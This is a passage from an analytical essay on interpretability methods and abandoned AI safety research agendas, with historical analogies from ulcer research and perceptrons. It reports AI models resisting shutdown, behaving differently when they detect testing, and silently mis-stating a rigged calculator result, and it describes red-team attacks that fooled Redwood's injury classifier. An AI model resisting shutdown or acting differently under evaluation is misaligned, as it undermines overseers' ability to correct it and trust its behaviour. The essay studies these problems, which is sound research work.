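But SAEs did play a part in the audit. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that latents related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became active more often over the later stages of training. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model along these latents. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, suppressing the representations made the model mention being tested much less often and sometimes made it misbehave more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

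SAEs helped to show a change inside the model, but a simpler method was better at acting on it. This fits the division of labour that DeepMind's team had already proposed. However, the case is weak evidence that SAEs can discover something new, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and anyone reading its answers could have noticed.

Anthropic used SAEs again in 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarises the methods, lists latents for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers measured which latents causally affected the model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper, *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, in which researchers used SAEs to find latents linked to problematic behaviour.

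In these cases, researchers with strong alternatives still found SAEs worth running. How much the SAEs contributed is unclear, because an audit before a release normally has no second team working on the same model without them. DeepMind's team knew of one counterexample to its own probing result. Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs made better detectors of personal information, although they were outperformed on English-only data.

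### Explanations in words

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of May 2026 is the most direct successor to the SAE, with a written explanation in place of the list of latents. If **h** is the list of activations, V the model that writes the explanation and R the model that turns the text back into activations, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h})) \rVert_2^2$$

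Both V and R start as copies of the model under study. V receives a fixed prompt with the activations inserted in place of one token and writes an explanation, which R reads. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first teach V to write summaries of the text that led to the activations, and teach R to reconstruct the activations from those summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. They then use reinforcement learning to reward V for explanations that let R reconstruct the activations more accurately, which raises the variance explained to 60–80%.

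V and R could develop a private code that rebuilds activations well but means nothing to a person. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. R could still use the altered versions almost as well as the originals, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The explanations are sometimes false, however. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. The explanations are more reliable about general themes than about details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Reconstruction improved during training while the rate of false claims stayed about the same, so here too reconstruction was a poor guide to whether a description is right.

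The method has already helped researchers find the cause of a real problem, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations showed that the model was already treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it started to reply. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. People had hoped to use SAEs to trace strange failures like this one to their source, among other uses.

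Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won the auditing game 12–15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Like the SAE, the NLA had been trained only on general data, but it had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had indirectly learned from the Oxford documents. The researchers also trained both tools at a layer where earlier work had found the relevant concept, so the comparison with SAEs is fair in that respect. But an auditor facing an unknown problem would not know which layer to choose, and the output of an NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. The win rate is therefore probably higher than an auditor could expect in practice.

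NLAs also take a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Once trained, V writes about 500 tokens for every list of activations it explains, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. An SAE or a probe could check every token, so it could still be the better choice for monitoring.

SAEs also remain useful for testing hypotheses that investigators get from an NLA's plain-language explanations. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers then traced the effects of SAE latents and found that a latent for "ends in 91" was active before the calculator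 returned anything and influenced the reply more than the latent for "ends in 92".

### If neurons are readable after all

Researchers turned to SAEs because there were neurons they could not interpret. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had drawn the wrong conclusion from such neurons.

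In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. They found a car detector in an image network that seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons, and this became the standard example. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network recovers the car from that combination of neurons.

Earlier work had found almost no interpretable neurons in the same network's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with more modern design choices, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds. Superposition would predict that they mix unrelated concepts to save space, but they did not.

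Better tools account for some of the change in language models. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* seemed to have several unrelated functions because the tool used only the text before each token. The neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word. Cammarata estimated that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of cases have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

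In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input raised the model's loss at predicting text by only 2.9%. They also studied which other parts of the network drive each neuron and use its output, and found that most neurons have a single function or one that clearly dominates. Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model could use the description to tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

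The 95% figure is limited evidence because the alternative was random text, which is usually easy to tell from text about a neuron's topic. SAEs with restricted directions had also scored well on a similar test. The 73% figure is better evidence because its test requires predicting how strongly a neuron responds at each token and measures the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

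In November 2026, Anthropic researchers separately reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. That same month, Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring the insides of models, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

If these findings hold up, much of the original reason for SAEs disappears. But the most ambitious hope for SAEs, a complete inventory of what a model contains, would become more realistic. A model has a known number of neurons, and they are part of its actual computation, so a list of them has no reconstruction error that could contain an undetected dangerous mechanism.

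Researchers could list every neuron and still not fully explain the model. In a model with a million neurons, each with a positive and a negative side, failing to understand 2–4% of those sides would leave 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed may matter for rare behaviour even though they hardly affect the average loss. Researchers would also have to explain the attention layers, which move information between tokens and contain none of these neurons.

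The neuron findings support DeepMind's decision to move away from SAEs, since better SAEs would have solved a smaller problem than people thought. But they count against the pessimism about reverse-engineering whole models that later accompanied the decision. They also raise the possibility that the more damaging mistake came in 2023, when much of the field stopped studying neurons directly. Researchers at the time had weaker tools and less interpretable models, so it isn't clear that they could have known better.

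### What DeepMind's team did instead

The clearest product of the team's new approach is the shutdown study described earlier. The team wanted to know whether resisting shutdown was a sign of a dangerous drive or had a harmless explanation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found that the cause was harmless confusion about which instruction took priority.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. DeepMind's team couldn't examine those models, but guessed that models trained heavily on programming may treat a script they can disable as another problem to solve. The explanation therefore holds for Gemini in this test, but not for every model that resists shutdown.

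Members of the team also worked on getting models to reveal secrets. Rajamanoharan, Nanda and Conmy co-wrote a 2025 paper that compared methods with and without access to a model's internals. The team later judged that the best available method was a very simple one, forcing the model to begin its answer with chosen words such as "My secret is". Sheshadri and colleagues used this method as one of their tools.

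Another new direction was model diffing, which means comparing versions of a model. Minder and colleagues, including Nanda, compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic. The differences at the first few tokens revealed the topic even when the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent given this information identified the topic much more accurately than agents that could only talk to the model. But in 2026, Nanda, Conmy and others published a paper whose title says that simple baselines are "competitive for model diffing". The new agenda had run into the same difficulty as SAEs, although this time the researchers checked for it within about a year.

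The team also regards probes that detect misuse as a practical benefit of working with model internals. This view follows directly from the harmful-intent experiment, where the linear probe worked unexpectedly well.

This is a respectable record, but it doesn't measure what the move achieved. Many of these papers have authors from several institutions, and Nanda also supervises researchers outside DeepMind, so some of the work would probably have happened anyway. The shutdown study required little more than reading what the model wrote and changing a prompt. A team still spending most of its time on SAEs could have done it, though it might not have thought to try something so simple.

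### The comparison nobody can make

To know whether the decision was right, someone would have to compare these results with what the same people would have found if they had kept working on SAEs. The lack of an SAE breakthrough since March 2025 is some evidence of what they would have found, but it is weaker than it seems because fewer people were looking for one.

Suppose there was a 30% chance that the main problems with SAEs had a solution waiting to be found. Suppose also that the field at full strength would have found it within 21 months with probability 60%, but that a smaller field would have found it with probability only 20%. These numbers are invented. If nobody finds a solution, the chance that one exists falls to

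$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7} \approx 15\%$$

with the field at full strength, but only to about 26% with the smaller one. A team that leaves an agenda and persuades others to leave makes it harder to find out later whether it was right.

Work on SAEs continued, so there is later evidence about the decision. The most informative evidence comes from the tests with planted goals and behaviours, because they fairly tested SAEs on discovery, the task SAEs were supposed to be best at. The results make it less likely that DeepMind gave up a tool that would soon have transformed audits, but a better dictionary, or an investigator who makes better use of the existing ones, could still get better results.

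The natural language autoencoder shows how hard it is to guess what a different choice would have led to. Anthropic developed it after keeping more of its effort on understanding models from the inside, which might suggest that DeepMind moved away from that work too soon. But the idea didn't depend on progress with SAEs. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar method in 2023, when the SAE boom was just beginning, so a field that had invested less in SAEs might have had their replacement sooner.

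## Other safety agendas that were dropped

When Google DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs, it published its scores, data sources and reasons, so people like Marks could dispute the decision in detail. Other safety teams have given up work they once had high hopes for, and some gave outsiders much less information for judging the decision. Three cases have first-hand accounts: a research institute that gave up its main programme, a young laboratory that dropped two agendas within about two years, and a small project at DeepMind.

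### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that turned to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, around 2003. In 2017 it began a research programme to find a different foundation for AI, one that would be understandable and controllable from the start. Developers normally build AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step until it performs well. Nobody designs the resulting network, so it's hard to know what goals it has learned. Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that some of the researchers hoped the work would eventually let them tackle the whole list of basic alignment problems.

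MIRI expected the programme to have room for many more people than Agent Foundations, its older work on a mathematical theory of reasoning. Agent Foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician, but the new work involved building software to test ideas, so good engineers could help. At the end of 2017 MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff in two years, and MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight. *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* described the unpublished research as a mixture of mathematics and implementation.

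The researchers judged their progress by "deconfusion", which Soares defined as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Soares's example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700, but which a student today can learn to reason about correctly. Deconfusion is real progress, but it's hard to measure as it happens, because people can feel less confused and still be wrong. Soares acknowledged that the evidence was mostly abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. MIRI also kept the technical details private, so outsiders couldn't judge the arguments.

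In 2018, nobody leading the project expected it to end soon. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

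MIRI dropped its 2017 programme partly because it thought dangerous AI might arrive fairly soon, so an approach that moved too slowly was worth leaving even if it might eventually have worked. The pandemic may also have contributed. Many of the researchers had moved into shared houses in the countryside, where they talked more, got feedback sooner and put more effort into experiments that could change their minds. MIRI called dropping the programme the biggest change of direction to come out of this, but didn't publish the experiments.

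Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the work and others explored new ideas, but MIRI didn't say how many did each. Its budget hardly changed. It spent slightly over $7.4 million in 2020 and forecast spending of $6 million to $7.5 million for 2021. The Agent Foundations team also stayed the same size over the next two years, so the 2020 verdict doesn't apply to that older research.

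After leaving the programme, MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its views, and chose a new direction only in 2023. In January 2024, it announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called this work the institute's new top priority. Later that year, in reply to Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of MIRI's communications team said that MIRI still did some alignment research, but much less than before.

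The two moves had different causes. In terms of the earlier eight-researcher example, the 2020 decision came from a fall in *a*, the value of the old agenda, when MIRI had no new agenda with a high value, *b*. By 2023, MIRI had become more pessimistic about all technical alignment work, including other people's, but *b* had also risen, because politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a halt was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week.

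Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the second move. In a footnote to the announcement, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that regulators and laboratories needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. A commenter objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem couldn't be solved. This is a fair objection to pessimism about the whole field, but it gives little reason to continue the particular programme that MIRI had tried for three years.

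Outsiders can't check MIRI's verdict on that programme. MIRI published other research in 2020, but warned that its public work was not representative of its work as a whole. One reason to think the verdict was sincere is that MIRI depended on donations and was telling its donors that its main project had failed. But that doesn't show which of Soares's three explanations is right. Someone considering a similar approach today would have to start almost from nothing to find out whether the theory was wrong or the researchers made avoidable mistakes.

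### Redwood Research and the injury filter

Shlegeris went on to help start Redwood Research, a small safety laboratory whose first safety project began in mid-2021. The project tried to make a language model continue stories without ever describing an injury. Redwood mainly wanted to show that researchers could prevent a chosen kind of failure almost completely, even when someone was trying hard to cause it. It hoped the methods would also work on much more dangerous failures than violent fiction.

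Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to estimate how likely a continuation was to describe an injury, and blocked the continuation unless the estimate was very low. They then used adversarial training, in which people they had hired looked for texts that fooled the classifier and the researchers added those texts to its training data. They also built these people a tool that showed which words were affecting the classifier's estimate and suggested replacements. Redwood Research initially announced that adversarial training had made the classifier more robust against unaided people, automatic paraphrasing and people using the tool.

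Redwood later added a note calling the announcement "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". The classifier still made mistakes on randomly chosen prompts, and adversarial training hadn't made them any rarer. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a member of the team found a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this continuation a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to let it through.

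A follow-up test showed that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. At a cut-off of 50%, much more lenient than the one used in practice, it judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set harmless, although people had labelled 79% of the similar rewrites in the training set as injurious. The team thought its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 such examples.

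The project's design had other problems. Redwood had asked its contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, which led them to write borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone's throat had been cut the day before. The classifier therefore saw few of the blatant failures that mattered most. The team also retrained it only once while collecting examples with the final version of the tool, so contractors could repeat the same trick many times. Given these problems, Redwood thought it had shown only that adversarial training doesn't succeed easily, not that it fails.

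When a reader asked why the team didn't fix these problems and continue, the team replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch and that it could learn faster on simpler tasks that a computer could check. So Redwood ended this project but continued with the agenda at first.

Some outsiders thought the result was predictable. One critic pointed out that hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to defend image classifiers against deliberate attacks, with little success. Another reader gave the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3, a larger model, which missed the injury when asked directly whether there was one but found it when prompted to go through the text step by step. The team answered that its attackers had designed the passage to fool one particular classifier, so a different model would naturally do better, and that the fair test was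 how long it would take to fool GPT-3 with the same tool. That is a good reply, but it also means that Redwood's published comparison should have included attacks on a larger model prompted in this way.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt later discussed why the first announcement had been too positive in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris recalled feeling pressure to make Redwood look strong because it was competing with Anthropic for staff. The project began with about six people and added more during its first six months, after which four continued. Shlegeris wished that Redwood had assumed its first project would go badly and had chosen one that took a month.

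### Redwood's interpretability work

In late 2021, before these problems were clear, Redwood decided that the injury project had gone well and split its research between continuing adversarial training and starting work on interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks the judgement about the injury project was premature.

Interpretability researchers often propose that a certain part of a network does a certain job, but in 2022 they had no standard way to test how good such explanations were. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* offered one. Suppose a network receives three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher claims that one part of the network, A, checks only whether the first number is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so if the claim is right, replacing A's activations on one input with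 those from the other should make no difference to the output. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement of this kind that an explanation allows, all at once, and measures how well the network still works.

For a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced, Redwood turned the result into a percentage:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

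Here L is the network's loss. The score is 100% if the network works as well as before and 0% if it does no better than when the researchers shuffle the correct answers. Redwood tested three claims about the network. Two combinations that left out one of the claims scored 88% and 84%, but all three together scored 72%, so the explanation got worse as it became more specific.

Redwood also tested the usual account of induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. The simple version recovered only 35% of the performance. This rose to 86% after the researchers allowed the heads to compare three tokens instead of one and added several other complications.

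It was hard to say whether 86% was good. A few months later, one author said their biggest regret about the research was believing that the meaning of such scores was clear. The author proposed judging explanations by whether they helped with some further task, such as finding inputs that make a model fail. DeepMind's team reached much the same conclusion about its SAE scores, but only after at least another year of work on SAEs.

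Meanwhile, Greenblatt was trying to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was". Researchers usually picked behaviour that looked easy to explain, but choosing between these two words mattered a great deal to the models' overall performance. Greenblatt found many small rules that added to and subtracted from one another, and there was no simple way to write them down. Shlegeris summed up the lesson as "what models are doing is cursed and complicated". Redwood never published most of this work.

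In December 2022, during a week's break in a training course on interpretability that Redwood was running, Shlegeris became steadily more sceptical of the approach. One reason was the low scores. Another was that when Shlegeris and Greenblatt listed practical uses for a model's internals, they nearly always found an easier way that didn't require a person to understand the model. They also felt that published papers had made existing explanations sound more complete than they were. Redwood abandoned this kind of research within a few months.

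Redwood spent the first half of 2023 on problems where access to a model's internals might give an advantage. In a project on detecting hidden triggers in models, simple baselines beat Redwood's more sophisticated methods, and Greenblatt thought the team had been slow to notice. Later that year Redwood moved to AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to.

In a later review of causal scrubbing, Shlegeris wrote, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations", and argued that few people had adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look as bad as they are. A commenter replied that others had used it with some success on very small models, and that an explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. This doesn't contradict Shlegeris, who was pessimistic about larger models.

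Nanda debated the question with Shlegeris and Greenblatt in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, which opens with a sceptical statement that existing work explains too little of models' performance to be close to useful. But the statement also describes the new results from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as mildly encouraging. Redwood's people had therefore left interpretability before anyone knew whether the method that attracted most of the field's later investment would work. Greenblatt has since wondered whether Redwood overcorrected and now does too little research with a small chance of a very large benefit.

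### Steering Gemini with trained vectors

Greenblatt also turned out to be right about a project at Google DeepMind. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to make the company's Gemini models more truthful by steering, and wrote up the project in early 2025. They used BiDPO, which is based on *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* by Cao, Zhang and colleagues. The researcher trains a vector, instead of averaging activations, so that adding it makes the right answer more likely than the wrong one and subtracting it does the opposite. Turner and Kurzeja hoped that the vectors would improve on ordinary finetuning and prompting, need only a few examples, and train quickly enough for developers to respond to new jailbreaks.

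They measured progress on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. They trained on 256 questions and tested on others. For comparison, they put the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt, and also tried LoRA, the lightweight form of finetuning. The first column is for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the second appears to be for an updated version of the same model:

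| Method | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| BiDPO vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

The vector outperformed prompting by about 12 points on the original version of the model but trailed it by more than two on the updated one. The vector hadn't become any worse, but the new model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. This raised the prompting baseline by 16 points and removed the reason for the project. An internal client that had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred one with written instructions.

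The table also shows that the vector had never beaten LoRA. Combining the two had raised the score on the original version to 93.3%, but the gain over LoRA alone was 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.7, so it could easily have been luck. The vector's deficit on the updated version is just as uncertain, at about six questions out of 256. Even so, the team had reason to drop steering, because only a clear advantage would have justified the extra trouble, and steering no longer had one.

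The vector initially seemed to raise accuracy on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise invented answers, from 25% to 56%. The team then discovered that its labels were all reversed. If every question had only two possible answers, accuracy had actually fallen from 75% to 44%. The team also concluded that HaluEval and TruthfulQA both contained many poor questions, so the real gain on TruthfulQA might have come from superficial patterns rather than greater truthfulness.

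Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and published these mistakes with the results. They thought they could have saved a lot of time by noticing earlier that the original Gemini 1.5 was unusually bad at learning from examples. Trying the same long prompt on another company's model might have shown them this. They remained interested in steering that switches on only in certain situations, but didn't say how many people had worked on the project or what those people did next.

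They also credited Greenblatt with having been more sceptical. Turner described noticing the urge to explain the bad results away, and realising that losing a bet was the most painful part. It became easier after Turner said aloud, "I guess I was wrong to be excited about this particular research direction."

The result was about making a model more accurate, and steering may still be useful for other purposes. Researchers using Google's open Gemma models later found that a newer kind of trained vector could suppress a concept even under jailbreaks that defeated a written instruction to do the same.

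### Which decisions outsiders could check

The cases differ most in what a sceptical outsider could do with the published account:

| | How the team judged progress | Simple rival | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Whether researchers felt less confused | None | The verdict and general reasons |
| Redwood's injury filter | How easily attackers could fool it | None at first; a reader later tried prompting GPT-3 | The paper, the correction and a blatant failure |
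| Redwood's interpretability work | How much performance an explanation recovered | None for the explanations | The method and scores, but not most of the work on "is" and "was" |
| Gemini steering | Accuracy on public questions | Prompting and LoRA | The scores and the mistakes, but not the model's activations |

The decision to end the Gemini project is the easiest to check, mainly because outsiders could run a strong competing method. They couldn't steer Gemini, since Google kept its activations private, but anyone with access to the updated model could put 256 examples in a prompt and see whether it scored about 95%. If it did, they could accept the decision without trusting the team's claims about its own method.

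Comparison with a rival approach is more useful than a precise score for deciding whether to stop. Redwood's causal scrubbing gave exact percentages, but nobody knew how high they had to be for an explanation to be useful, so two people could agree on a score of 72% and still disagree about whether to stop. Redwood published the method, and researchers using its code found that a wrong explanation could get a perfect score if replacing activations helped the network on some inputs as much as it hurt it on others. This flaw inflates scores, so it doesn't explain the low ones that discouraged Redwood.

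A single failure can be nearly as easy to check as a comparison if the team's goal was strict enough. Redwood wanted a filter that never let an injury through, so one sentence about exploding eyes that got past it was enough to show that it had failed. The same sentence would have been weak evidence against a filter that only had to be better than the previous one. Even with the strict goal, outsiders couldn't conclude from the failure whether to give up on adversarial training, because Redwood had found so many ways to do the project better.

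Fast feedback helped only when the team looked for problems with its work. Redwood needed less than an hour to find the blatant failure, but found it only after publishing the paper and expanding based on the project. Turner and Kurzeja also had fast feedback, but still trusted reversed labels for a while. MIRI was in a much worse position because it had no quick test that could have shown it was wrong and no outsiders who could have pointed out a mistake.

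None of the teams published enough to show whether it moved the right number of people. The scores can support stopping a project, but deciding how much effort to move also requires knowing what else the team could have done. Redwood came closest to explaining this, in a conversation recorded years later.

Openness also affects whether work on an agenda continues after a team leaves. Other researchers kept using causal scrubbing after Redwood lost interest, and anyone can train a steering vector on an open model. Nobody outside MIRI could take over its 2017 programme, so most of the work stopped when the few people who understood it lost hope.

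## Telling a premature exit from a justified one

Nobody knows yet whether any of the dropped safety agendas deserved more time. Neural networks and the search for bacteria that cause stomach ulcers are easier to judge, because both eventually succeeded after most people had given up on them. Later success alone doesn't show that people were wrong to leave, since they couldn't have known what would turn up decades later. An exit is premature only if the evidence available at the time, or evidence that could easily have been gathered, favoured keeping more effort on the agenda.

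### Ulcers and the wrong stain

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In the first half of the twentieth century, some doctors blamed stomach acid, others bacteria, and others stress. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,100 people. Palmer found no spiral bacteria and concluded that the ones other researchers had reported came from the mouth and multiplied only after death or close to an ulcer.

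According to the usual story, this study stopped the search for about three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall resumed it in Australia. In *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984), they reported spiral or curved bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including almost everyone with an ulcer. The bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers, and antibiotics can eliminate it.

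Palmer drew the wrong conclusion from a sound observation. Palmer had coloured the samples with haematoxylin and eosin, which show tissue structure very well but show these bacteria poorly. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain. Silver staining was already routine in syphilis research, and a 1940 paper had stressed its importance for finding bacteria in the stomach. Palmer cited that paper but didn't use the stain.

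The large number of biopsies could not make up for this. Let u be the probability that the stain fails to show the bacteria even when they are there. If the stain had worked even moderately well, more than 1,100 biopsies without a single sighting would have been practically impossible, because about half the population probably carried the bacterium. So if bacteria were common, the chance of Palmer's result was roughly u, and if there were none it was 1. The study therefore changes the odds like this:

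$$\text{odds of bacteria after the study} = u \times \text{odds before it}$$

A reader who started at even odds and put u at 0.2 should have ended at about 17%, whether Palmer had examined 100 people or 1,100. To learn more, Palmer needed to reduce the doubt about the stain. Researchers had known since the 1890s that dogs have spiral bacteria in their stomachs, so Palmer could have tried the stain on a dog's stomach first.

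Palmer probably mattered less than the usual story suggests. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of these discussed them in any detail, while 145 mentioned acid. The search covered only one database and one language, but these limits don't easily explain such a large difference.

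The hypothesis had lost support for several reasons. Two early researchers had each blamed a particular kind of bacterium, and others couldn't reproduce their results. One of the two, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended removing them. Surgeons had also found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers. Doctors could reasonably conclude that Rosenow was wrong, but they had no comparable evidence against other bacteria in the stomach itself.

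Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. They seem to be right, since a better stain was available and easy to try. The exit was premature for the field as a whole, even though a surgeon with an operation that worked had little reason to look for bacteria.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

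The perceptron is an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold t. Rosenblatt's learning rule adjusts the weights after each mistake, and it will find weights that solve a task if any exist.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that for some simple tasks there are no such weights. The smallest example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

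$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

If both weights are above t, their sum is above 2t. Since t isn't negative, the sum is also above t. This contradicts the last condition, so more training or data can't help.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to networks with a single layer of trainable weights. A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do more, but they doubted that the perceptron's attractive properties, such as its learning rule, would carry over. They called this an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that checking it was an important research problem. Readers who thought the book had refuted neural networks in general mistook this judgment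 for a proven result.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for a 1996 history and found that the book didn't end the field by itself. Before it appeared, several groups had already tried to train networks with more layers, had little success and moved to other work. Symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, was attracting more of the money. Olazaran argues that people came to believe the book had decisively refuted neural networks partly because this justified funding symbolic AI instead. Research on neural networks shrank greatly, but a few people, such as Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, continued it.

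The field lacked a good way to train the hidden layers. With a hard threshold, a small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve and works backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed. Paul Werbos described a version in 1974, but the method became widely known only in 1986, through work by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

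Leaving neural networks was easier to defend than neglecting bacteria. Researchers had tried and failed to make the stronger version work, and there was no obvious simple experiment, comparable to trying a different stain, that would have changed their minds. Moving most people to other work was probably reasonable, but leaving so few on a question that even the critics called important is harder to justify.

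### When everyone hears the same bad news

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to introduce a model in which a field drops the better of two methods even though each researcher behaves sensibly. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes a simple version. The researchers all know that method A works half the time. Method B works slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + φ, but they know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + φ or 0.5 − φ.

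Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who put this above 50% try B n times, and the others use A. They all then update their beliefs on their own results and those of the people they are in contact with. By Bayes' rule, s successes in n trials of B change the odds that B is better by the factor

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varphi}{0.5-\varphi}\right)^{2s-n}$$

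Zollman set φ to 0.001 and n to 1,000. B then succeeds 501 times per batch on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so roughly one batch in ten has 480 successes or fewer. A batch with exactly 480 lowers a researcher's belief that B is better from 53% to 49%, so the researcher switches to A. If the whole field sees the batch, everyone who only slightly favoured B switches at once. Once nobody uses B, there are no new results to correct the mistake.

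Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each person sees only two neighbours' results. The ring was slower but more often settled on B, the better option, because an unlucky batch of results reached only three people and the rest kept testing. In one reproduction with ten researchers, the ring was right 97% of the time and the fully connected group 89%.

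Rosenstock and colleagues found that this advantage depends on B being only very slightly better. The table combines their results for six researchers with the share of batches that would mislead someone:

| B's success rate | Batches of 1,000 with fewer than 500 successes | Advantage of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | Clear |
| 0.51 | 25% | About 2 percentage points |
| 0.53 | 3% | Practically none |

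Larger groups and larger batches also shrink the advantage of sharing less. With 100 researchers and B at 0.501, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took about 20 rounds to agree. The ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that, instead of sharing less, researchers should gather more data or spend some time on methods they currently think are worse.

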